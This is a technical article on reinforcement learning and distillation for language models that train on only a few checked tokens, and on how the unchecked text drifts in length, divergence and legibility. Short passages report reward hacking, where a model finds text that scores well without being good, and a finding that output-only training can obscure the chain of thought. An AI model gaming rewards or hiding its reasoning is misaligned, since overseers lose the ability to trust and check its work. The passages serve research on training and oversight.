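# Training on a small fraction of generated tokens: what happens to the text left unchecked

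## How a training signal reaches some tokens and not others

Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as words, parts of words, digits and punctuation marks. A model first learns to predict the next token across a large body of existing text. In post-training, developers train it further, often on its own responses, to improve skills such as mathematics and programming. This stage needs a signal that separates good responses from bad ones, and the signal often depends on only a small part of each response. A program may compare the last line of a solution with a known answer and ignore the rest. A fact-checking system may look up the names and dates in a biography. A stronger model may correct one or two tokens out of several thousand. Training can still change how the model writes everything else, including the length of its responses and whether a reader can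 follow them. Few experiments have measured that change directly, and most date from 2025 and 2026.

### The basic update

To write a response, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. Qwen3, the family of open models from Alibaba that many of these experiments use, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. If $x$ is the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is the response, then $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to token $y_t$ after the prompt and all earlier tokens. The probability of the whole response is the product of these probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token.

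Reinforcement learning works on that sum. The model writes a response, some procedure gives the response a reward $R$, and the trainer adjusts $\theta$ so that responses with high rewards become more likely. In the basic form, which *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) sets out, the adjustment follows

$$(R(x,y) - b(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

averaged over many prompts and responses. The baseline $b(x)$ is an estimate of the reward to expect on that prompt, and subtracting it makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction. The difference $R - b$ is the advantage. Because the logarithm is a sum over tokens, the update splits into one piece per token:

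$$\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ points in the direction that raises the token's probability fastest. The sign of $A_t$ determines whether the model moves in that direction or the opposite one, and its size determines how strongly. In the simplest case every $A_t$ equals $R - b$, but the formula lets it vary from token to token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) fits a range of training methods into the same expression. They differ in where the text and the reward come from, and in how they compute the coefficient on each token's gradient.

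### Three sources for the advantage

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network, the value network, to estimate at each point in a response how much reward will follow. A token's advantage compares the outcome with that estimate, so two tokens in one response can receive different advantages even when the only reward arrives at the end. PPO also limits each update. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a fixed fraction, commonly 20%, in the direction set by its advantage, moving it further does not improve the training objective. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that the value network is hard to train when only the last token gets a reward.

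*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the value network. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this leaves one fewer set of model weights to hold in memory. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight responses are correct and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so every token in a correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the reward.

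On-policy distillation needs no reward for correctness at all. A student model writes a response, and a teacher model then reads it and assigns its own probability to each token the student chose. The advantage is

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

which is positive where the teacher finds the token more likely than the student does. A single pass of the teacher over the text yields all the scores, as the AI company Thinking Machines explains in *On-Policy Distillation*. What the scores measure is the teacher's preference at each point, given everything the student has already written. Thinking Machines illustrates this with a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the student does the arithmetic and forgets that ice melts. The teacher's heaviest penalties fall on tokens that open the misleading phrases. The final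 answer is wrong and draws no penalty, because after that reasoning it is exactly what one would expect.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Two quantities recur in nearly every experiment on this subject. Entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

If a model can continue only with "so" or "but", and each has probability 0.5, the entropy is 0.693 (using natural logarithms). It falls to 0.325 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and to 0.056 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. Most tokens in real text resemble the last case. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, collected more than a million tokens of Qwen3-8B's mathematical reasoning and found that about half had entropy below 0.01. Only a fifth exceeded 0.672, which is close to the entropy when "so" and "but" are equally likely.

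KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

Suppose the student assigns probability 0.9 to "so" and 0.1 to "but", while the teacher assigns 0.5 to each. The divergence from student to teacher is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or 0.368, while the divergence from teacher to student is 0.511. On-policy distillation uses the first, called reverse KL in its literature, and the example shows why the advantage above helps reduce it. The advantage is log(0.5/0.9) = −0.588 if the student writes "so" and +1.609 if it writes "but". Weighted by how often the student writes each, these average to −0.368, the negative of the divergence. One sampled token can therefore be used to estimate the comparison across the whole vocabulary. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes this sampled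 version as the most widely adopted, and *Muted Distillation* (2026) uses it because the full comparison does not fit in memory.

### Checked tokens and trained tokens

A trainer can leave tokens out of the update by multiplying each one's loss by a mask. For a single response the masked loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} m_t\,\ell_t(\theta)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response and $t$ runs over their positions. The mask $m_t$ is 1 if token $t$ contributes to the loss and 0 otherwise. In its simplest form, the token loss $\ell_t$ is $-A_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, and lowering it performs the update described earlier. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this loss with PPO's limit built into $\ell_t$. Masks are also routine in less extreme settings. *CriticSearch* (2025),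 which trains models to use a search engine, masks out the text the engine returns because the model did not write it.

The weight of each trained token depends on what the summed loss is divided by. Liu and colleagues divide by the full length of the response, whereas *TIP* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026), a study of token selection in distillation, divides by the number of selected tokens. With two trained tokens in a response of 4,000, each carries a weight of 1/4,000 under the first rule and 1/2 under the second. Common optimisers rescale gradients and so cancel much of a constant factor, but under the first rule a trained token still counts for less in a long response than in a short one.

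The mask determines which tokens are trained, meaning that they contribute a gradient. A token is checked if its own content or score enters the training signal. Tokens can be trained without being checked, and vice versa.

Training with an outcome reward checks only a few of the generated tokens but updates the model on all of them. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, trained its R1-Zero model this way in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For math problems, one rule compared the boxed answer with the correct one and another checked for the tags around the reasoning, but nothing constrained what the reasoning contained. GRPO, the training algorithm, then gave every token in the response the same advantage. A correct answer therefore raises the probability of earlier false starts and digressions by the same rule as it does the decisive step.

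A mask reduces the number of tokens trained on, but it doesn't necessarily change which tokens are checked. In *Not All Tokens Are Needed*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compute the reward from the complete response, then drop about half the tokens at random from the gradient. They divide each remaining token's loss by its probability of being kept, so a probability of 0.5 doubles the loss. Averaged over many random masks, the update equals the one that uses all tokens, though any single update is noisier. Without a similar correction, masks that select tokens for a property, such as high entropy or an extreme teacher score, lack this guarantee and can change what the training optimises.

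Claim checking suits long answers with no single correct ending. A system picks out the factual statements, checks each against a source, and combines the results into a score, such as the share of statements that are supported. Only the tokens in those statements are checked, but the trainer usually applies the score to the whole response, so a paragraph's ordering and transitions receive the same training signal as its dates. In principle, the trainer could give different parts of the response different scores. *DeepSeekMath* did something similar for the steps of a solution. A reward model scored each step, and each token's advantage was the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward.

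This example counts the checked tokens and the trained tokens in a 4,000-token solution that ends in a five-token boxed answer, leaving aside any check on format. The percentages are coverage, the share of generated tokens that are checked or trained.

| Training method | Checked tokens | Trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward, no mask | 5 (0.125%) | 4,000 (100%) |
| Outcome reward, mask keeping the top 20% by entropy | 5 (0.125%) | about 800 (20%) |
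| On-policy distillation, no mask | 4,000 (100%) | 4,000 (100%) |
| On-policy distillation, two-token mask | 2 (0.05%) | 2 (0.05%) |

The 800 is an average, because Wang and colleagues, who introduced this top-20% mask, rank tokens by entropy across a batch of responses, not within each one. The five answer tokens may well be missing from the 800, because the reasoning has often determined the answer by the time the model writes it, so entropy there is low. When all five are missing, the reward depends on tokens that contribute no gradient.

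In the last row, Liu and colleagues keep only the tokens with the highest and lowest advantage, but the teacher has to score all 4,000 tokens to find them. The other 3,998 scores are used only to pick these two and don't enter the loss. They also tried such masks using PPO with an outcome reward, where the same solution would have five checked tokens and two trained ones.

### Why anyone trains this way

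Checking an answer takes little computation, and Sang and colleagues note that computing the reward typically takes much less than running the model over the text. Judging the reasoning would require another model or a person. DeepSeek did not use a neural reward model on reasoning tasks because such models were open to reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds text that scores well without being good, and because retraining the reward model took substantial computing power. DeepSeek also suspected that human ideas of proper reasoning would hold the model back.

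Human labels do not fully solve the problem. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of step-by-step judgements by trained annotators, are wrong. Even so, in the same paper GRPO performed better with a score for every step than with a score for the outcome alone. This suggests that developers leave the middle of a solution unchecked mainly because good judges are scarce and expensive.

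The main reason to use masks is to save memory. During the backward pass, which computes the gradient, the hardware must hold the model's raw scores for every vocabulary entry at every trained position. For one 4,000-token response and Qwen3's vocabulary, that is about 608 million scores, or 1.2 gigabytes at two bytes each. If only two of the tokens are trained, it is about 304,000 scores. Over a whole training run with a Qwen3 student, Xu and colleagues found that peak memory fell from 72.0 to 38.1 gigabytes when they trained on half the tokens. Training on a tenth reduced it only to 35.3, presumably because most of the remaining memory was for things a mask does not affect.

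The savings in time are smaller, because a masked token still has to pass through the model for later tokens that depend on it. Sang and colleagues avoided some of this work by cutting each response at a random point and training only on the part before the cut. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced peak memory by 18% and the time for forward and backward passes by 29%. The cut has to be random because a rule that always kept the first half would never train on the final answer. Neither masking nor cutting reduces the time spent generating responses, which is around 70% of training time in profiles that Sang and colleagues cite. Liu and colleagues needed as many responses for two-token training as for ordinary distillation. Accuracy is a stronger argument for masks, since some matched or beat training on every token, as the top-20% mask did for Wang and colleagues.

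Developers can also score different parts of a response for different goals within one training run. When DeepSeek trained the full R1 model, it based the helpfulness reward on only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, while the harmlessness reward covered the entire response, including the reasoning.

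## Why text that nothing checks can still change

A reward that depends on five tokens of a 4,000-token response still changes the parameters the model uses to write all 4,000. The unchecked text can change because the same parameters produce the checked tokens, because it follows tokens that have changed, because it tends to appear in successful responses, or because it takes up space that rewarded text could use. Several of these effects can occur in the same training run, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

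### Shared weights

A language model uses the same parameters at every position in a text, so training on a checked token can also change the unchecked text. Suppose the next word at some point in the unchecked text is either "so" or "but", and the two have equal scores, giving each a probability of 0.50. Training on a checked token elsewhere raises one parameter by 2. If that parameter enters the score for "so" with weight 0.5 and doesn't affect the score for "but", the score for "so" rises by 1 and its probability becomes $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, even though the training signal had nothing to do with that word.

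Real models have billions of parameters, and Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out how the effects add up. After one small update on a response of $L$ tokens, the log-probabilities at position $m$ of any other text change by approximately

$$-\eta \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathcal{A}_m\,\mathcal{K}_{m,l}\,\mathcal{G}_l$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $l$ runs over the positions in the response used for training. The residual $\mathcal{G}_l$ is the gap between the model's predicted probabilities and the target at position $l$, and it sets the direction and strength of the update. $\mathcal{K}_{m,l}$ measures how similarly the model's parameters affect the scores at positions $m$ and $l$. $\mathcal{A}_m$ depends only on the current probabilities at position $m$ and converts a change in scores into a change in log-probabilities.

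A mask sets some of the residuals in this formula to zero. With two trained tokens, only two terms remain in the sum, but those terms have their own values at each of the other 3,998 positions. A position is unchanged only if it has almost nothing in common with either trained token, or if the two terms cancel.

Ren and Sutherland tested the formula on supervised fine-tuning, a related setting in which a model learns to reproduce given responses and every token is checked and trained. They fine-tuned models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples and tracked the probabilities of responses that the training never included. Rephrasings of a training response became more likely at first, then less likely as the training response took up more of the probability. Random shuffles of the same words, which have little in common with ordinary English, only became less likely. The models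 also became steadily more likely to answer one training question with the response to another, which Ren and Sutherland suggest may explain some fabricated answers.

Penalising one token can also make other, unpenalised tokens less likely, while the most likely token gains probability. If three tokens have probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, one gradient step of size 1 against the least likely changes them to about 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and prove it for a simple model with a single layer of scores. They also observed it in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Over eight epochs, the log-probability of the model's own top choices rose from −113 to −63, while every other type of response they tracked became less likely. They suggest that concentrating probability in this way makes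 repeated phrases easier to produce.

The squeezing effect is worst when the penalised text was already unlikely, as it often is in DPO when the rejected responses come from another source. In GRPO the model writes its own responses, so the penalised tokens tend to be more probable and the effect should be milder. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) still lists GRPO among the methods that push probabilities down in this way.

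Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, looked for such side effects under a sparse signal, a reward for the final answer alone. For each maths question they generated eight responses, made one GRPO update, measured how much the likelihood of the correct responses had changed, and reset the model. Many correct responses gained very little, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model a significant share became less likely. When Deng and colleagues removed the penalties on wrong responses, the gains were several times larger for many questions. Gains were smallest on questions where a wrong response was nearly right, or was right but in the wrong format. There, the penalty fell on steps that the correct responses also contained. But removing all penalties also lowered average performance by 1.3% on the one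 model where they compared training with and without them.

### Changed context

A model can write very different text even if its probabilities after any given passage stay the same. Suppose its solutions start with either "Let" or "Try", and average 300 tokens after "Let" and 900 after "Try". If training raises the probability of "Try" from 0.2 to 0.6 without changing how the model continues either opening, the average length rises from 420 tokens to 660.

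A changed token can affect only the tokens after it, so a change near the start of a response can alter more of the text than one near the end. The effect also depends on whether the response could plausibly have gone another way at that point. Wang and colleagues call their high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" for this reason, and *IAPO* (2026), a method for shortening reasoning, cites their work as identifying critical decision points. Training on two tokens per response could therefore alter whole solutions if both are forks, but very little if they fall in the middle of a routine calculation.

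To separate this effect from that of shared weights, one can feed the trained model text that the original model wrote and compare the two models' next-token probabilities at each position. If the probabilities differ at only a few forks, changed context accounts for most of the drift. If they differ throughout, shared weights or direct training must have contributed. The research note *Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* gives both explanations for its finding that penalising a property of the output also suppressed that property in the unchecked reasoning before it.

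### Credit by association

GRPO spreads an outcome reward evenly over a response, so a phrase can be reinforced just because it appears in a response that earns a high reward. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) treats the lack of information about individual steps as a central difficulty of training on outcome rewards, since different chains of reasoning can reach the same verified result.

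Suppose half of all responses to a question are correct. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of 0.5, tokens in correct responses have an advantage of +0.5 and tokens in wrong ones −0.5. Suppose also that a filler phrase such as "as we can see" does nothing to help but occurs in 60% of the correct responses and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 60% of the responses that contain it are correct, so its average advantage is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5, or +0.1. GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, here 0.5, which doubles this to +0.2.

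A positive average advantage does not by itself make the phrase more likely at the points where the model might write it. For example, the model may tend to write "as we can see" once a solution is already going well. Responses that omit the phrase at such a point mostly succeed too, so the alternatives also receive a positive advantage. Over enough responses, the pushes towards the phrase and its alternatives cancel. The phrase can still become more common, because training favours the solutions that contain it. If every response became correct and 60% of correct responses still contained the phrase, its overall frequency would rise from 50% to 60%.

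The cancellation holds only on average, and each update uses a limited number of responses. *OPPO* (2026) defines a token's ideal advantage as the change it makes to the expected reward, which is zero for tokens in an inert phrase. When every token is instead given the advantage of the whole response, the randomness of the reward affects every position. Each update can therefore make unchecked text more or less likely, with no consistent direction across updates.

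Credit can be more clearly misplaced when a response earns several rewards. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives the example of a database query in which only the selected column is wrong. The credit from other rewards outweighs the penalty, so training reinforces the entire query, including the wrong column. The paper proposes running the model over the response twice, with and without the information the verifier used, and placing most of each reward's advantage on the tokens whose probabilities differ between the two runs. *SAEPO* (2026) has a similar aim but chooses the tokens using interpretable features extracted from a model's internal activity.

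### Uneven token weights

The cancellation also requires that the phrase and its alternatives carry equal weight in the update. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, examined what happens when a training method gives some tokens more weight than others. If $X_t$ is what token $t$ contributes to the original objective and $\varphi_t$ is its weight, the method in effect adds a second objective:

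$$\Delta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t X_t\,(\varphi_t - 1)\Big]$$

This term averages zero when the weights are random with a mean of 1, as in the corrected random masks of Sang and colleagues. If the weights depend on some property of the token, its average may not be zero, in which case the optimiser follows the term at every step. Dong and colleagues call this objective-level hacking. Unlike reward hacking, it can happen even when the reward is perfectly accurate.

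Reinforcement learning systems usually generate text with one program and compute gradients with another. Small differences in arithmetic give the same token slightly different probabilities in each, even though both use the same parameters. Growth in this gap is a symptom of unstable runs, in which accuracy also falls.

Dong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, on maths problems. Starting from a stable configuration, they multiplied the weight of tokens with a probability below 0.1 by 1.2, 2 or 3. The gap began to grow in all three cases, faster with larger weights, and the model's performance declined irreversibly. Reducing the weight of those tokens also made the gap grow. Random weights with a mean of 1 did not, which supports the claim that bias, rather than noise alone, causes the problem.

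PPO's limit on updates can introduce the same bias, because it removes only some tokens from the gradient. It removed less than 0.4% of tokens in these runs, yet the gap grew faster under stricter limits. Dong and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which a growing gap distorts the weights further, because the two programs differ most on improbable tokens.

The effect was much weaker in a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Over the same number of steps, the gap grew by about 2% in a dense model with 7 billion parameters and by 88% in the mixture-of-experts model, although the two trained on different data. These experiments checked only the answers but trained on nearly all tokens. A mask that keeps only the tokens with extreme teacher scores would be a far larger distortion under the same formula. Dong and colleagues did not test such a mask, and they measured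 accuracy, entropy and the numerical gap, which reveal little about whether a person could still follow the text.

### Competition for a limited budget

The remaining explanation comes from economics. A writer might have 10 units of effort to divide between two qualities, $a$ and $b$, where the value of the result is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$. An even split gives a value of 4.47. If only $a$ is rewarded, the writer moves all 10 units to $a$, and the value falls to 3.16. The value may rise at first, depending on the initial split. If the writer starts with 2 units on $a$ and 8 on $b$, the value rises from 4.24 to 4.47 as the split becomes even, then falls as more effort moves to $a$.

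Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this problem for workers with several tasks. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, a worker chooses how much effort to give each task and bears a private cost for it, while the employer sees only noisy measures of performance and pays a wage that rises linearly with them. If the employer can measure only task 1, and the worker puts some effort into both tasks, the best bonus rate is

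$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the benefits to the employer of a little more effort on each task, $r$ is the worker's aversion to risk, and $\sigma_1^2$ is the noise in the measurement. The $C$ terms are second derivatives of the worker's cost. The most important is $C_{12}$, which is positive if effort on one task makes the other harder and negative if it makes the other easier. With no noise and both benefits equal to 1, the best rate is $1 - C_{12}/C_{22}$, which is 0.5 if the ratio is 0.5 and 1.5 if it is −0.5. So employers should reward the measured task less when the tasks compete and more when they support each other.

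Under stronger assumptions, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best linear contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even for a worker who does not mind risk. They assume that both tasks draw on the same pool of attention, that the job is worthless if the worker entirely neglects the unmeasured task, and that the worker will put in some effort without a bonus. Any bonus for the measured task would then draw all of the worker's attention away from the unmeasured one.

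Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, applied a related idea to AI systems whose objectives omit some of what people value. In their model, the world has several attributes, and people are better off with more of each. The system's objective includes only some of these attributes, and raising any attribute uses up part of a limited resource. Their first theorem is that if the system optimises this objective until the world settles into a fixed state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the system could lower it, use the freed resource to raise an included attribute, and score better.

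The lowest value may be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which optimisation makes people worse off without limit. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the example with 10 units of effort, $b$ cannot fall below zero, so the damage stops at 3.16. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the system can hold the omitted attributes fixed, a suitably chosen objective produces only real gains. A KL penalty is an attempt to do something similar for text by discouraging a model from moving far from a frozen reference model.

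The analogy is closest when responses are near a length limit. If a problem needs 3,900 tokens of working and the limit is 4,000, a 300-token explanation can push the answer past the limit, and a response with no answer gets no reward. Training on the answer then favours dropping the explanation. If the working needs only 600 tokens, both fit easily and the limit creates no such pressure. A worker would still have a private reason to do less, which is to save effort, but nothing in the model's update plays that role unless the reward or the limit favours less text.

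The analogy fits fluency and correctness poorly because they often support each other. A model that garbles an equation has to continue from the garbled version, so it is less likely to reach the right answer. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, $C_{12}$ is negative. The argument behind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem also fails here, because spoiling the equation frees no resources that could improve the answer. But this protects only the text that the answer depends on. A reminder of what a symbol means may help the reader without making the model more accurate, and training on the answer does not reward keeping it.

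In one small open experiment, the quality left out of the reward did collapse. The experiment used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 grade-school maths problems, with eight responses per problem and a limit of 512 tokens. The prompt asked for the final answer inside a pair of tags. In one run the reward depended only on the tags, in another only on whether the correct number appeared anywhere in the response, and in a third on both, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7.

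| Reward | Format compliance, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Answer only | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| Format and answer | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

The reward in the format-only run checked only a small part of each response, and it did not check the answer. Most of the drop in accuracy came by step 20, when accuracy was down to 0.060 and format compliance had reached 0.968. From then on, nearly every response earned the full reward, so the advantages were close to zero and nothing pushed accuracy back up. Tags and correct answers were compatible, since both improved when the reward covered both. One possible reason for the collapse is that responses with little working reached the closing tag more reliably within 512 tokens, but confirming that would require the response lengths.

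The experiment used one random seed, a very small model and 50 test problems. It also took the last number in each response as the answer, so a change in layout could account for part of the drop. The direction of an effect may also depend on the model. When a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the answer-only reward, its format compliance rose from 0.230 to 0.398.

### Tokens that are already nearly certain

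Much of the unchecked text will probably stay as it was, because pretraining leaves few tokens at even odds, the starting point used in the calculation for shared weights. About half of Wang and colleagues' tokens had an entropy below 0.01. In a choice between two tokens, an entropy of 0.01 means that the favourite has a probability of about 0.9987. Lowering the favourite's score by 1 would reduce this to 0.9965, whereas the same change would take a token from 0.50 to 0.27.

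Nearly certain tokens also have little influence on others. In Ren and Sutherland's formula, the strength of a token's influence depends on its residual, one minus its probability, which is about 0.0013 for a token with probability 0.9987 and 0.5 for one at even odds. Many nearly certain tokens just complete a word. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a word's first token largely determines the rest. Spelling, grammar and copying numbers from one line to the next should therefore withstand a weak training signal better than the choice of method or the decision to recheck an answer.

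A token's near-certainty protects it less against a change of context, because its probability depends on the text before it. If the model chooses a different token where several are plausible, it may go on to write an equally fluent passage that is twice as long. Small pushes in the same direction can also add up. Seven pushes of 1 against the most likely token would lower its probability from 0.9987 to 0.41.

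## Distillation that trains on one or two tokens per response

A mask that keeps only extreme teacher scores removes most of the small contributions to an update and leaves the large ones. Liu and colleagues used such a mask to distill Qwen3 teachers into Qwen3 students, training on as little as one token per response. No other token's score entered the loss, so the supervision was sparse. They were studying how well the students would reason, but some of their measurements also show what happened to the text they did not train on.

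### Choosing the tokens

A token's score is its usual advantage in on-policy distillation, the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. Liu and colleagues compared training on every token with six masks:

- **One random token** from each response.
- **The highest-score token** in each response.
- **The lowest-score token** in each response.
- **Both** the highest- and lowest-score tokens.
- **0.1% at random**, which keeps three or four tokens in a typical response.
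- **Both tails**, which keeps the top 0.05% and the bottom 0.05% of scores in each response.

A summary table in the paper has the highest- and lowest-score rules the wrong way round. The definitions here follow its text and formulas.

The highest score in a response is typically above 3, which means the teacher gave the token more than 20 times the student's probability. Since the teacher's probability cannot exceed 1, the student's must have been below 5%. The highest-score rule therefore trains on tokens that the student was unlikely to write and the teacher rates much more highly, and the update makes them more likely. The lowest score is typically below −16, which means the student's probability was at least nine million times the teacher's. The student may have been confident or unsure when it wrote this token, and the update makes it less likely.

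The training problems came from DAPO-Math-17K, a set of about 17,400 mathematics problems. On each pass through the set, the student wrote one response of up to 8,192 tokens to each problem. Students with 1.7 billion parameters made two passes and larger students made one, so training on one token per response used about 35,000 tokens in a whole run for the 1.7B students and 17,000 for the larger ones. With a 1.7B student and a 30B teacher, the highest-score rule selected 0.0176% of the generated tokens for training, which implies that the student wrote about 200 million tokens.

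### Accuracy

The table gives the mean percentage of correct answers on 90 competition problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT February 2025, with eight attempts per problem. "Base" marks a model without post-training. The GRPO teachers are Qwen3-4B-Base after one or five passes of reinforcement learning.

| Student | Teacher | Before | All tokens | One random | Lowest | Highest | Both | Both tails |
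|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B-Base | 4B, GRPO ×1 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| 1.7B-Base | 4B, GRPO ×5 | 1.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 4B-Base | 4B, GRPO ×1 | 6.1 | 11.4 | 9.4 | 10.1 | 12.4 | 12.6 | 11.5 |
| 4B-Base | 4B, GRPO ×5 | 6.1 | 16.1 | 10.8 | 14.3 | 16.4 | 15.4 | 14.3 |
| 1.7B | 4B-Instruct | 8.7 | 26.1 | 15.1 | 24.4 | 28.6 | 28.3 | 28.6 |
| 8B | 30B-Instruct | 19.3 | 49.6 | 37.1 | 49.7 | 49.6 | 49.9 | 52.5 |
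| 4B | 30B-Instruct | 19.2 | 47.6 | 32.9 | 48.2 | 44.9 | 51.4 | 52.1 |
| 1.7B | 30B-Instruct | 8.7 | 27.5 | 15.6 | 26.8 | 29.0 | 28.9 | 30.1 |
| 8B | 4B-Instruct | 19.3 | 47.5 | 29.9 | 42.8 | 48.1 | 49.3 | 46.1 |

Training on one random token per response improved every student, though usually by much less than training on all tokens. With the 30B teacher, the 1.7B student's accuracy rose from 8.7% to 15.6% with one random token and to 27.5% with all tokens. Training on only the lowest-scoring token raised accuracy to 26.8%, nearly as high as with all tokens, and training on only the highest-scoring token raised it further, to 29.0%.

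The highest-score rule's lead over full training in that pair is 11 correct answers out of 720, so it is safer to call it a tie. Liu and colleagues conclude that at least one mask matched or beat full training in every pair. On mean accuracy, this is true of eight of the nine pairs. In the other, the 1.7B base model with the five-pass teacher, full training reached 7.5% and the best mask 5.8%. Picking the best of six masks after seeing the results also favours the masks, and the paper's confidence intervals account for randomness in sampling answers but not for differences between training runs. Even so, the two-token mask beat full training in all five pairs with an instruction-tuned teacher, which would be unlikely if the other tokens were essential.

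The reason the best rule varies is less clear. Liu and colleagues argue that a small student cannot reproduce everything a large teacher does, so reinforcing one choice after another may pull it in incompatible directions, whereas penalties only remove bad choices. As evidence, they cite the highest-score rule's poor results with small students on a second measure, the chance that at least one of up to 128 attempts is correct. The mean accuracies only partly fit this argument. The base version of the 1.7B model did worse with the highest-score token than with the lowest, but the post-trained version did better with the highest-score token under both teachers.

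Coverage alone does not predict accuracy either. In other runs, Liu and colleagues trained on every token whose score fell below a threshold. For the 4B student with the 30B teacher, a threshold of −2 kept 3.1% of tokens and gave 45.1% accuracy, while −8 kept 0.17% and gave 48.1%. Accuracy fell to 39.7% at −16, which kept 0.012% of tokens, and to 21.4% at −32, barely above the untrained student. The spread of tokens across responses also seems to matter. With the 1.7B student, a threshold of −16 kept 0.034% of tokens and gave 19.7% accuracy, but the lowest-score rule, which takes one token from every response, gave 26.8% with 0.025% of tokens.

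### What happened to the rest of the text

The next table covers the 1.7B student and 30B teacher. Liu and colleagues had each model answer the test problems, then computed the reverse KL divergence between the model and the teacher at every position of the model's responses.

| Trained tokens | Accuracy (%) | Divergence from teacher | Mean length of correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 8.7 | 0.368 | 1,524 |
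| All | 27.5 | 0.190 | 7,831 |
| One random | 15.6 | 0.299 | 2,744 |
| Lowest score | 26.8 | 0.260 | 6,519 |
| Highest score | 29.0 | 0.750 | 15,294 |
| Both | 28.9 | 0.374 | 8,669 |
| 0.1% at random | 25.6 | 0.267 | 6,619 |
| Both tails | 30.1 | 0.404 | 9,441 |

Full distillation minimises divergence from the teacher, so higher accuracy normally comes with some assurance about the whole response, because the student now writes more like a model that presumably writes well. The highest-score rule also raised accuracy, but it doubled the divergence, whereas full training nearly halved it. Divergence was measured at every position in a response, not only on the kind of token the rule selects. The student was therefore reaching correct answers through text that the teacher would have been less likely to write, and accuracy does not measure whether that text was still easy to follow.

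Greater divergence doesn't prove damage, because a student can also diverge from its teacher by using different notation or rechecking its work more often. Each student is scored on its own responses, so a change in what it writes also changes the text on which it is compared with the teacher.

Whether the student moved toward or away from the teacher depended on the rule for choosing tokens. Divergence from the teacher fell in all nine pairs with one random token or the lowest-score token, though in one pair the lowest-score token reduced it by almost nothing. Divergence rose in six pairs with the highest-score token. This fits Dong and colleagues' argument that weighting tokens by some property can add an unintended objective, since a rule that almost always rewards and never penalises no longer minimises the original divergence. The initial distance between the two models also matters.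 When the teacher was the 4B student's own base model after one pass of GRPO, the highest-score rule reduced divergence from 0.082 to 0.001.

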